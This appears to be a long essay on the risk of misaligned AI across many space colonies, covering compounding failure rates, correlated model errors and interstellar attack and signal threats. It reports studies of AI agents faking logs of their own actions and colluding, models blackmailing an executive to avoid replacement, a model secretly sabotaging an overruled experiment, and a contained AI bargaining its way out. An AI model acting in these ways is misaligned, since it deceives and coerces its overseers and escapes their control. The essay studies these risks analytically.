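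The agents were pursuing a goal nobody intended, and the model most involved was a new internal one. METR did not examine how the model's training had produced this behaviour, so we can't tell from this case whether old methods failed on a stronger model or somebody left out a step. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Other developers had similar trouble, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions cases at Anthropic. None of these companies had solved alignment as a colony's founders might have, so their record is a poor basis for estimating the colony's failure rate. It does show that a developer can make many useful and mostly well-behaved systems without learning enough to predict how the next one will behave.

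Among the agents' reasons for joining in, METR found a general inclination to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A colony that relied on copies of its AI to examine one another, or on the old AI to examine the new one, would need to know that the examining AI would report faults rather than hide them.

The investigation was an example of AI-assisted alignment research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much for them to read. They used about $400,000 in computing credits and delegated much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". Their assistant was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the test. It found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions,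 but it missed several others, including faking by the agent that had set up the main message board. METR thinks it probably missed them because the tampering was often too complex for it to follow.

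## How small failure rates add up across colonies

An aligned AI's help can make each alignment attempt safer, but colonies may make so many attempts that small risks add up. The simplest estimate of the total risk assumes that every attempt has the same failure rate and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others.

Call the failure rate *p*. One attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, two attempts both succeed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and *N* attempts all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance that at least one fails is therefore given by the same formula as in the unilateralist's curse:

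1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose 100 million colonies make one attempt each, and each attempt has a one-in-100-million chance of failing. On average there will be one failure, but the chance of at least one is 63 percent rather than 100 percent, because sometimes there will be two or three failures and sometimes none. When *p* is small, the chance of at least one failure is very close to 1 − *e*<sup>−*pN*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. This chance depends only on *pN*, the average number of failures, so making ten times as many attempts raises it as much as making each attempt ten times as likely to fail.

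The table uses two of the earlier totals, 100 million attempts if each colony modifies its AI once and 100 billion if each upgrades it every thousand years for a million years.

| Failure rate | At least one failure in 100 million attempts | At least one failure in 100 billion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | virtually certain | virtually certain |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 63% | virtually certain |
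| 10<sup>−10</sup> | 1% | more than 99.99% |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10<sup>−13</sup> | 0.001% | 1% |

To keep the chance of even one failure below 1 percent, colonies would need a failure rate per attempt of about one in ten billion for 100 million attempts, and about one in ten trillion for 100 billion.

Ord also arrived at one in ten trillion, in his forum comment about 100 billion settled star systems. He thought humanity might reduce its existential risk to 1 percent per century within a few centuries without great difficulty. But if any one system could destroy all the others, they would have to share that 1 percent, and he was less sure that such a low risk per system was possible. Even if they managed it, the combined risk of 1 percent per century would compound to 63 percent over 10,000 years.

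Forethought calls it a "statistical inevitability" that some star system will go badly wrong, through misaligned AI or in another way, if billions of galaxies each contain millions of settled systems, even if the risk for each system is very low. This is true if the risk is one in a million. But with 10<sup>15</sup> systems, a risk of 10<sup>−17</sup> each would leave about a 1 percent chance that any of them fails. Whether failure is inevitable therefore depends on how low the risk per system can go, as well as on the number of systems.

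### Estimates for the first superintelligence

The closest thing to an estimate of the failure rate comes from surveys about AI on Earth. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Separate groups answered differently worded questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent for two of the questions and 10 percent for another, which asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI.

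The third question is the closest to misalignment, but its higher answer makes little sense, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Some of the difference must come from the wording or from who happened to answer. Respondents also disagreed widely. For one of the questions with a median of 5 percent, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent, which implies that a minority gave much higher figures.

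The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from May and June 2026, about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2 percent if progress is slow.

None of these figures is a failure rate in the sense used here. They include disasters that people cause deliberately, and they cover every AI system deployed on Earth over many decades, so the risk of a single attempt could be much lower. But they leave out any misaligned superintelligence that people contain, which would count as a failure here. The examples below start from 5 percent because it is a round number of about the right size.

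Reducing the failure rate from 5 percent to one in ten billion would require a 500-million-fold improvement. Surveys are little help in judging whether that is possible, because people's estimates of very small risks are unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded, and were much lower when it included examples of unlikely events. Across 100 million colonies, a thousandfold increase in the risk per colony would raise the total risk from 1 percent to near-certainty.

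### Failure rates that fall with experience

So far the hundred-millionth attempt has been as dangerous as the first. If people learned from each attempt, later ones would be safer.

Suppose the failure rate halves with each attempt, as in the earlier example of an AI and its successors, but starts at 5 percent. The rates never add up to more than 10 percent, and the chance of at least one failure levels off at 9.7 percent. The first five attempts account for 9.4 percentage points of that. If people made those five attempts on Earth, all later colonies together would add only about 0.3 percentage points. After 29 halvings, the failure rate would be below one in ten billion.

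The result is very different if learning is slower. Suppose the failure rate on attempt *k* is 5 percent divided by *k*, so it is 2.5 percent on the second attempt and 0.05 percent on the hundredth. The chance of at least one failure reaches 61 percent after 100 million attempts and 73 percent after 100 billion. It tends towards certainty, but reaching 99 percent would take more than 10<sup>39</sup> attempts, far more than the colonies of one galaxy would ever make.

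A failure is certain in the long run if the failure rates of all the attempts add up to a sum that grows without limit. If the sum has a limit, there is some chance that no attempt ever fails, provided that no single attempt was bound to fail. The argument for near-certainty therefore needs more than its second step, that the failure rate does not fall to zero. In the halving example, the rate never reaches zero, but there is a 90 percent chance that no attempt ever fails.

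A failure rate that stops falling is more dangerous than one that keeps falling. Better knowledge of alignment may not prevent settlers from skipping a safeguard, losing a record or installing an upgrade incorrectly. If the rate halves with each attempt until it levels off at one in a billion, 100 million attempts have about an 18 percent chance of producing at least one failure. If it stops falling at one in ten million, at least one failure is virtually certain.

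### Learning across light-years

Halving the risk after each attempt also requires people to try one after another and to hear how the earlier attempts went, and colonies would often do neither. If 100 million colonies made their first attempt in the same year, none could learn from the others, because even the nearest neighbours would be several light-years apart.

Suppose these colonies upgraded their AI in waves and the failure rate halved after each wave. If each colony's risk in the first wave was *p*, its total risk over all the waves would be *p* + *p*/2 + *p*/4 + ..., which approaches 2*p*. Half the risk would come from the first wave, before the colonies had learned anything. To keep the total risk across all colonies below 1 percent, the first wave would need a failure rate of about one in 20 billion. Even if the colonies learned enough from the first wave never to fail again, that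 wave would still need a rate of about one in ten billion. Learning after departure can therefore do very little to make up for a method that was inadequate at departure.

This is less of a problem if people settle the galaxy slowly. Radio signals travel much faster than ships probably will, so a colony founded 50,000 years after the first ones could learn what had happened to many of them before it changed its own AI. It would have to decide which reports to believe, since a misaligned superintelligence might falsely report that all was well. The worst case is a galaxy full of established colonies that all decide to upgrade their AI at about the same time.

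Even a long run of successes would be weak evidence that the failure rate is very low. After *n* attempts without a failure, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3/*n*. A million successes in a row would therefore be consistent with a rate of three in a million, which would mean about 300 failures among 100 million colonies. Showing that the rate is at most one in ten billion would take about 30 billion successes in a row.

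Engineers have the same difficulty with software that lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates such software needs. They add that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at such rates. No feasible number of trials could show a failure rate of one in ten billion, so founders who wanted to be confident in that rate would need to understand why their method worked.

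### One flaw in every colony

Suppose every colony installs the same upgrade from home, and the upgrade has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes any AI misaligned. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 percent, whether there are ten colonies or 100 million. If each of 100 million colonies instead designed its own upgrade, with an independent 1 percent chance of failure, at least one failure would be virtually certain.

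In general, if *q* is the probability of a shared flaw, the chance of at least one failure among identical systems is simply *q*. Colonies may add mistakes of their own, each with probability *p*, and the total is then:

*q* + (1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>]

With *q* at 1 percent and *p* at one in ten billion, 100 million colonies have a total risk of about 2 percent. If *p* is instead one in 100 million, the total risk is about 64 percent, and the shared design hardly helps. Copying a good design therefore protects colonies only if they make almost no mistakes in installing and running it.

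### Not knowing the failure rate

Colonies can share a risk even if their systems have no flaw in common. Suppose they all use the same alignment method, and there is a 50 percent chance that its failure rate is 10<sup>−15</sup> and a 50 percent chance that it is 10<sup>−3</sup>. At the lower rate, 100 million attempts will almost certainly all succeed, while at the higher rate about 100,000 will fail. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 50 percent.

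Averaging the two failure rates before applying the formula would be a mistake, because the formula assumes that the attempts are independent. With the average, about one in 2,000, it gives near-certainty. But the attempts are not independent for someone who doesn't know the failure rate, since they would learn from news of one failure that the method was bad and that many other colonies were in danger.

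Ord similarly says that the objective probability of disaster has to be extremely low, but that people don't have to be equally confident that it is. The objective probability can be thought of as the share of attempts that would fail if a vast number of colonies used the method. Suppose people are 99 percent sure that this share is 10<sup>−12</sup> and fear that otherwise it is 10<sup>−3</sup>. Over 100 million attempts, the chance of at least one disaster is then about 1 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that they are wrong about the method.

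An alignment method can be much more reliable than its users have grounds to believe. Its failure rate could therefore be as low as one in ten billion, even if nobody can ever be 99.99999999 percent sure that a superintelligence is aligned. The users' doubt still matters, because if they are only 99 percent sure that the method works, they can't put the total risk much below 1 percent. But they should count that doubt once, rather than once per colony, so it doesn't make a failure somewhere nearly certain.

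Uncertainty about the failure rate also makes the number of colonies less important. Suppose someone has no idea what the rate is and considers every power of ten between 10<sup>−15</sup> and 10<sup>−1</sup> equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in 100 million attempts is then about 52 percent, and a thousand times as many attempts would raise it only to about 73 percent. The range is arbitrary, and a narrower one could give almost any answer, but someone this uncertain has no reason to consider failure nearly certain.

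### Whether separate designers make the same mistakes

Colonies that build their own AI may not take independent risks. Software engineers once hoped for independent failures from N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and follows the majority. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases. Six never failed, and the worst failed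 in about 1 percent of cases.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, given how often each one failed, but this happened in 1,255 cases. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, when fewer than one was expected. But at least one program failed in only 16,461 cases, compared with the roughly 18,830 expected, because the same total number of failures was concentrated in fewer cases.

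About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that ordinary testing catches the mistakes that only one person makes and misses the common ones.

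Both explanations could apply to colonies that have had no contact for 50,000 years. If nearly every designer makes the same few mistakes in alignment, distance would not protect anyone from them. Testing might make the remaining flaws more alike, because they would be the ones hardly anybody thinks to test for. Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one small program and may not extend to others. They conclude that separate versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

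### Shared mistakes in language models

According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with writing several versions of the same program. Whether this improves reliability depends partly on how similar the models' mistakes are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continued, the most capable AIs in different colonies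 might make especially similar mistakes.

The 60 percent figure describes what happens once two models are both wrong, and not how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the latter. If two systems have failure rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the chance that both fail is:

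*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]

The first part is the chance that both fail if their failures are independent. The second is what correlation adds, and it is zero when *ρ* is zero.

Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open models true and false claims and used probes, simple tools that read a model's internal activity, to see which claims each model accepted. With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But pairs from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often as pairs from the same family (8.9 versus 9.8 percent of the time). With another kind of probe, mixed pairs did so slightly more often than same-family pairs. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study in which nine leading models acted as judges and together provided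 only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Correlation raises the chance of both colonies failing by a far larger factor when failures are rare. Suppose two colonies each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both colonies fail is one in a trillion. With a correlation of 0.26, that chance is about 260,000 times higher. The chance that at least one fails falls only from 2 in a million to 1.74 in a million.

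Models from different developers also give similar estimates of the danger of AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers one of the questions from Grace and colleagues' survey. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. If colonies asked their AIs whether a risky upgrade was worth it, many might receive the same advice, even if it was bad.

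### Shared misbehaviour

Wrong answers differ from wrong goals, so a closer comparison is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which placed 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. Models that would normally refuse harmful acts sometimes committed them when the acts were necessary to pursue their goals. In one scenario, a model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* gives the blackmail rates: 96 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 95 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79 percent for DeepSeek's R1.

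Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers concluded the cause was more fundamental than one company's approach. The scenario left the models few other options, so the rates do not estimate how often they would misbehave in ordinary use. But the similar rates across companies are still informative, because all the models faced the same situation.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic's models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, no longer blackmail people in these tests. One developer can therefore correct a fault that other developers' models share, at least in the situations it knows to test.

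Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures. In one simulation, an AI working in a research laboratory objected to an experiment, and its managers overruled it. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one, and the other ten models never acted covertly. But all twelve models, across every developer, sometimes interfered without permission and told the team about it.

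That contrast may be partly an artefact of the simulation. Lynch and colleagues developed it by trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warn that a slightly different version might have brought out the same behaviour in other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model.

Today's developers train their models on much of the same text and read one another's research, so we should expect their models to be somewhat similar. Colonies that left with the same founders' methods would probably have even more in common at first. After 100,000 years of separate development, they might share little except the difficulty of the alignment problem. Their failures would then be less correlated, though Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests some correlation would remain.

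### Fewer failures or larger ones

Knowing how strongly colonies' failures are correlated would not be enough to work out the total risk. Suppose colonies make 100 million attempts, with an average failure rate of one in a thousand and a correlation of 0.26 between the outcomes of any two attempts. If about a quarter of the risk comes from one shared flaw and the rest from separate mistakes, at least one failure is virtually certain, because the separate mistakes alone would cause about 74,000 failures on average. But the same correlation could arise because all the colonies use a method that is probably almost perfect but has a small chance of being very bad. In the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of this situation, the chance of at least one failure is only about 5 percent. The total risk depends mostly on how much risk each colony would still run if the shared method were sound.

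Correlation does not reduce the average number of failures. Suppose 100 million colonies split equally among several AI designs, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and make no other mistakes. On average, a million colonies fail however many designs there are, but the total varies more when there are fewer designs.

| Separate designs | Chance that at least one colony fails | Chance that every colony fails |
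|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10<sup>−20</sup> |
| 100 | 63% | 10<sup>−200</sup> |
| 100 million | virtually certain | virtually zero |

Forethought describes the same trade-off for its nightwatchmen, where more designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed and let its star system go rogue.

If one misaligned superintelligence could destroy every other colony, a single design would be the safest choice in the table, because any failure would destroy them all. If each failure stayed within its own star system, ten designs would be far better than one. The chance of at least one failure would rise from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent, but the colonies would almost certainly not all fail.

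## What one misaligned AI could do to other colonies

Suppose 100 million colonies produce ten misaligned superintelligences, and each one ruins only its own star system. Then 99.99999 percent of the colonies are unharmed. But if even one of the ten can reach every other star system, there may be no colonies left. Garrett's hope that some worlds would survive another world's mistake also depends on how far the damage can spread.

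A misaligned AI could harm other colonies by attacking them, by seizing empty star systems they would have settled later, or by sending signals that corrupt their computers or mislead their people.

### Attacks on settled systems

In 2025 Stone compared space with Earth to argue that attackers would win. Countries have taken thousands of years to develop, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone expected destructive power to keep growing until not even a benevolent superintelligence could defend against it.

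Lukas Finnveden replied that defenders probably have the advantage in space. To destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area, with a narrow laser beam or a precisely aimed rock. The defender can make the attacker miss by moving things unpredictably. Finnveden said this was only one argument and he wasn't very confident, but he put the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50 percent.

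Even a small change in velocity could make a space habitat very hard to hit with a laser from light-years away. As a rough calculation, suppose a misaligned AI fires at a habitat ten light-years away. The AI sees the habitat as it was ten years ago, and the beam will take another ten years to arrive, so the AI has to predict twenty years of movement. If the habitat changed its velocity by just one metre per second at the start of that period, it will be about 630,000 kilometres from where the AI expected, which is farther than the Moon is from Earth. The AI doesn't know which way the habitat went, so with a beam 100 kilometres in radius, it would have about 40 million places to aim. From 1,000 light-years away, it would have about 400 billion. A reader of Rendall's post cited an estimate even less favourable to attackers, that lasers are useless beyond about one light-second against anything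 that can dodge.

Planets are much easier targets because their orbits are predictable. Wiblin (2026) describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of an imagined war between two neighbouring galaxies, each belonging to one technologically mature civilisation. If the attacker combined lasers from stars across its whole galaxy, it could destroy Earth in a fraction of a second. An AI with only one star would be far weaker, but a star like the Sun gives off enough energy to break up Earth, about 10<sup>32</sup> joules, in several days. Killing everyone on the surface would take much less energy. Nobody would see the beam coming, because no warning can travel faster than light.

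Millidge therefore advises living in scattered habitats on changing orbits. But scattered computers take longer to exchange information, and a forum commenter who put the chance of defence dominance at 80 percent conceded that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge. Settlers who crossed space to live on a planet might also not want to leave it.

An attacker could also use missiles that steer themselves. At 90 percent of the speed of light, each kilogram of missile carries as much energy as about 28 million tonnes of TNT, so it needs no explosives. Unlike a laser beam, a missile can correct its course as it approaches. But it travels more slowly than light, so the defender may see it coming, and pushing it off course takes far less energy than launching it did. Changing its sideways speed by one metre per second a year before impact would make it miss by more than 30,000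 kilometres, unless it had enough fuel to steer back. Invasion ships are even easier to spot, because they have to brake on arrival and their exhaust points towards the defender.

The defender's advantage is smaller when the two sides are closer together. The galaxies Millidge considers are 2.5 million light-years apart. A missile at 90 percent of light speed would take about 280,000 years longer than light to cross that gap, so a defender who saw the launch would have that long to prepare. Between stars ten light-years apart, the warning would be only 13 months, or five weeks if the missile traveled at 99 percent of light speed. Millidge thinks the defender would have only a small advantage at this range.

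Wiblin also assumes that both sides are equally advanced and that the defender has prepared. A misaligned superintelligence might instead face a young colony with one inhabited planet and no superintelligence of its own. One of his readers suggested that an attacker with far more industry could send more missiles than the defender could stop. Another thought it rash to assume that such an advanced civilisation would still fight with ships, lasers and bullets.

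By February 2026 Stone also leaned towards thinking that fundamental physics favours defence, though the size of the advantage seemed hard to determine. Stone still put the chance that some disaster could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 percent, depending on the day, because dodging would not help against something like vacuum decay.

### Whether distance gives colonies time to get ahead

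Attackers able to beat today's defences might not arrive until those defences had improved. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue that self-replicating machines sent to wipe out life across a galaxy would eventually become ineffective, because colonies on the far side would have advanced by millions of years before the machines arrived.

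This argument is strongest if the machines are slow and never improve. At 1 percent of the speed of light, they would take ten million years to cross 100,000 light-years, while news of the first attacks would arrive in 100,000 years. But their maker could send them better designs by radio. At 99 percent of light speed, the machines would be hard to update, but they would cross the galaxy in about 101,000 years, giving the most distant colonies only about 1,000 years' warning. The extra time also would not help if every colony had already reached the limits of technology.

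Wright and colleagues accept that the machines might adapt and succeed. They can set this case aside because they are asking why astronomers see no galaxy-wide civilisations, and machines that conquered a galaxy would count as one. Colonies in the machines' path would still be in danger.

They also argue that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not rule colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime. A misaligned AI might not have that limit, because it could live indefinitely and send copies of itself to govern whatever it conquered. However, the copies might diverge from one another, like any isolated colonies.

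### Whether it would want to attack

A misaligned AI would not necessarily want to conquer its neighbours. Rendall thinks that an AI would need a strange set of motives to hunt down settlements that had cut themselves off. A reader replied that the same doubt could be raised about an AI on Earth and the inhabitants of a remote island. An AI that wanted all available matter for computing would have a reason to take both the island and the distant settlement.

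Whether a misaligned AI would attack another colony depends partly on how many resources the attack would use up. Wiblin gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If taking a well-defended galaxy uses up more resources than the galaxy contains, the AI ends up with fewer paper clips than if it had not attacked. It would still take a weakly defended colony next door. Well-defended colonies therefore have less to fear from an AI that seeks resources than from one that values destruction for its own sake or expects its neighbours to attack first.

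If a disaster that colonies could not defend against were possible, an AI that didn't mind dying could also threaten to set it off unless other colonies handed over part of their territory. The same threat would be less convincing from a colony that cared about its own future.

### Seizing empty star systems

A misaligned AI could take unsettled star systems without fighting anyone. Defence dominance makes this worse because it protects whoever arrives first. If a prepared colony is nearly impossible to dislodge, so is a misaligned AI that has had a few thousand years to build defences. Wiblin expects the settlement of the universe to work like a land grab, with ownership settled more or less permanently in the first few million years.

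The loss therefore depends heavily on when the AI appears. Suppose settlers are expanding into 10,000 light-years of empty space at an average of 10 percent of light speed, including stops. A misaligned AI takes over a frontier colony and sends out probes that average 50 percent. The probes reach the far edge in 20,000 years, when the settlers have advanced only 2,000 light-years, so most of the region could belong to the AI. If the AI instead appears 5,000 light-years behind the frontier, its probes need 12,500 years to catch up with the settlers, who claim another 1,250 light-years in the meantime. If it appears after people have settled the whole region, no empty space is left for it to seize.

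The AI's speed advantage disappears if everyone already travels about as fast as physics allows. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) finds that when two technologically mature groups race and can see what each other is doing, the one with more resources completely shuts out the other. An AI that controlled one colony out of a million would start with a tiny share of the resources, which should put it at a great disadvantage. But the other colonies could use their greater resources only if they learned of the race in time and joined it, and colonies 1,000 light-years away would hear nothing for the first thousand years.

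Sandberg also finds it effective to expand slowly nearby first, to gather the resources for fast expansion over long distances. A misaligned AI on a sparsely settled frontier could do this before anyone noticed, but in an old, crowded region it would run into claimed systems almost immediately.

The race could leave even the winners worse off. Forethought warns that competitors might burn up the resources they were racing to claim by using the energy of whole stars to launch more and faster probes. This would favour competitors with "locust" values, who care only about acquiring and consuming. Forethought is unsure how much would be wasted, because nobody knows how quickly a civilisation could extract most of a star's energy. If excellent probes needed few resources, little would be wasted, but the misaligned AI could build them too.

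A misaligned AI could deprive the colonies of most of their future by seizing resources, without destroying any colony. This is more plausible than galaxy-wide conquest, since it requires only speed and an AI that wants more resources. But colonies that can defend themselves keep what they have, and if several groups are expanding in different directions, one misaligned AI is unlikely to get everything.

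### Signals that take over a colony

A signal travels at the speed of light and takes almost no resources to send, so a misaligned AI would need fewer resources to reach other colonies this way than any other. Rendall's main objection is that a signal needs a receiver. He expects some groups to settle new worlds to get away from everyone else, for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others to cut contact because they fear infection.

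He doesn't think isolation would be perfect. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century never stopped everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at persuading people to listen to its signals. But an isolated colony could use its own superintelligence to enforce a ban on listening. Only a minority of colonies would need to succeed. If one in a hundred of 100 million colonies cut contact and half of those stayed isolated, 500,000 colonies would be safe from signals.

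Readers objected that a killer probe needs no receiver, and that sending one would be much easier than sending a human colony. One doubted that distance would help much, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. That is a good point about settlements around the Sun, but other stars are thousands of times farther away than Pluto. Rendall answered that a colony able to detect a probe would probably have the advantage over it. He made an exception for colonies that had returned to pre-modern conditions, which would be the safest from signals but helpless against a probe.

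Most colonies would presumably want to stay in touch, so they would need a way to read messages safely. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) examines this problem for a message from aliens. People could print a simple picture and study it on paper, so only its meaning could do harm. A long technical message would need a computer. Even a document written in TeX, a typesetting language scientists use for equations, could carry a virus, because TeX can express any computer program. If the sender had compressed the message, the instructions for unpacking it would also be code, with far too many steps to carry out by hand.

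In one example, a message contains an AI that offers to answer questions. Cautious officials run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 percent more computing power. Accepting this trade, which looks reasonable, starts a series of bargains with no obvious end. The AI might also learn that a guard's daughter is dying and offer to save her. Even a small chance of escape each year adds up, so unless that chance keeps shrinking, the AI eventually escapes.

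Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can be certain of making a complex message safe, so the recipient must either destroy it or accept the risk. They recommend reading it because they think the danger is very small and the possible benefits are very large. That judgement concerns unknown aliens, most of whom might be friendly. A colony that knew a misaligned superintelligence was broadcasting nearby would have good reason to decide differently.

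A message from another colony could also be more dangerous than one from aliens. Aliens would have to guess how human computers work, but a misaligned AI from a neighbouring colony would know the languages, the file formats and perhaps the exact AI that received its messages. If it was a copy of that AI, it might also know which argument had led to its own failure. It could then broadcast the argument at the speed of light to every other copy and, because they share its design, spread the same failure to them.

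Unlike people receiving an alien message, colonies could agree on secret keys before departure and reject any message without a valid digital signature. This would stop a stranger, but not an AI that had taken over a colony and its key. Colonies could also accept only short plain-text messages and display them with a simple program that doesn't run any code. This would block viruses, but an AI could still try to persuade the people who read its messages.

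A completely isolated colony, one that ignores all outside messages, won't be warned if its AI has a flaw or learn what went wrong elsewhere. It also won't know about an approaching attack unless its own telescopes detect it. Isolation therefore makes most sense for a colony that trusts its own AI more than it trusts other colonies' messages.

### Backups against disasters that spread

In the same forum comment as his estimate for 100 billion star systems, Ord models how settling more planets can first reduce the risk to a civilisation and then increase it. In his model, each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation on every planet. If at least one planet survives the century, its people can resettle the others.

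With *n* planets, the chance that all of them destroy themselves in the same century is 0.1<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one destroys everyone follows the same formula as for alignment attempts, and is roughly *n* in a million when *n* is small. The table gives each risk in chances per million per century.

| Planets | All destroy themselves | One destroys all | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
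| 1 | 100,000 | 1 | about 100,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2 | about 10,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | virtually zero | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | virtually zero | about 632,000 | about 632,000 |

The risk is lowest with six planets. Beyond six, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and a million planets have a 63 percent chance of destroying themselves every century. Ord chose these figures only as an illustration. Different figures would change the safest number of planets, but the risk would still fall and then rise as long as each planet had some chance of destroying all the others.

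For misaligned AI, the equivalent of the one-in-a-million chance is the chance that a colony produces a misaligned superintelligence, multiplied by the share of these AIs that destroy every colony. Suppose each of a million colonies has a one-in-10,000 chance per century of producing one, so about 100 appear each century. If one in a hundred of them destroys every colony, the chance that everyone is lost is 63 percent per century. If one in 10,000 does, the chance falls to 1 percent, and if none can, it is zero.

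The chance that a misaligned AI would destroy other colonies depends partly on physics. Many misaligned superintelligences could probably build a weapon that has no defence if such a weapon is physically possible, but none could if it isn't. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it is possible, and that one misaligned AI in a thousand would want to use it. With 100 new misaligned AIs per century, about 10,000 would appear in 10,000 years. If the weapon is possible, around ten of them would use it, so destruction is virtually certain. The total risk is therefore about 20 percent, and another 10,000 years would barely change it. A rare motive would delay the disaster, but over a long enough time the risk depends mostly on whether the weapon is possible.

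A misaligned AI might also conquer a few neighbours and then stop. Suppose each colony that falls leads on average to the fall of *R* others. If *R* is 0.5, an average of two colonies fall, including the first. If *R* is 0.9, ten do. If *R* is above 1, the conquests may never stop, although many chains of conquest would still die out early. In a simple model where each conquest is a matter of chance, about 18 percent of chains would continue indefinitely at an *R* of 1.1. Defences can therefore fail against some attacks and still end the spread if they keep *R* below 1, though *R* must be well below 1 to save most of the neighbours.

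Ord assumes that survivors can resettle lost planets. This is too optimistic for misaligned AI if defenders have the advantage, because the AI would still be there and the survivors would have to attack it. Suppose no misaligned AI ever leaves its own star system, but nobody can remove one either. If each colony has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per century, about 10 percent of the original colonies would be lost after 100,000 years and 63 percent after a million, so a region could lose most of them even if no AI spreads. To avoid this, the failure rate would have to keep falling, or people would have to found new colonies faster than old ones fail.

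### Harm that never leaves one colony

A failure that stays in one star system can still be terrible for the people or other minds inside it. A misaligned AI might keep its colony's inhabitants alive in misery, or create vast numbers of digital minds and use them in ways that make them suffer. Forethought points out that if space is defence-dominant, outsiders may be unable to stop this, because the defences that protect a peaceful colony from invasion would also let an AI keep rescuers out.

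Outsiders might not know that a colony's AI was misaligned. Forethought notes that computers running one kind of mind probably look much the same from space as computers running another. An observer could measure a star system's waste heat without learning whether there were any minds there, or whether they were happy or suffering.

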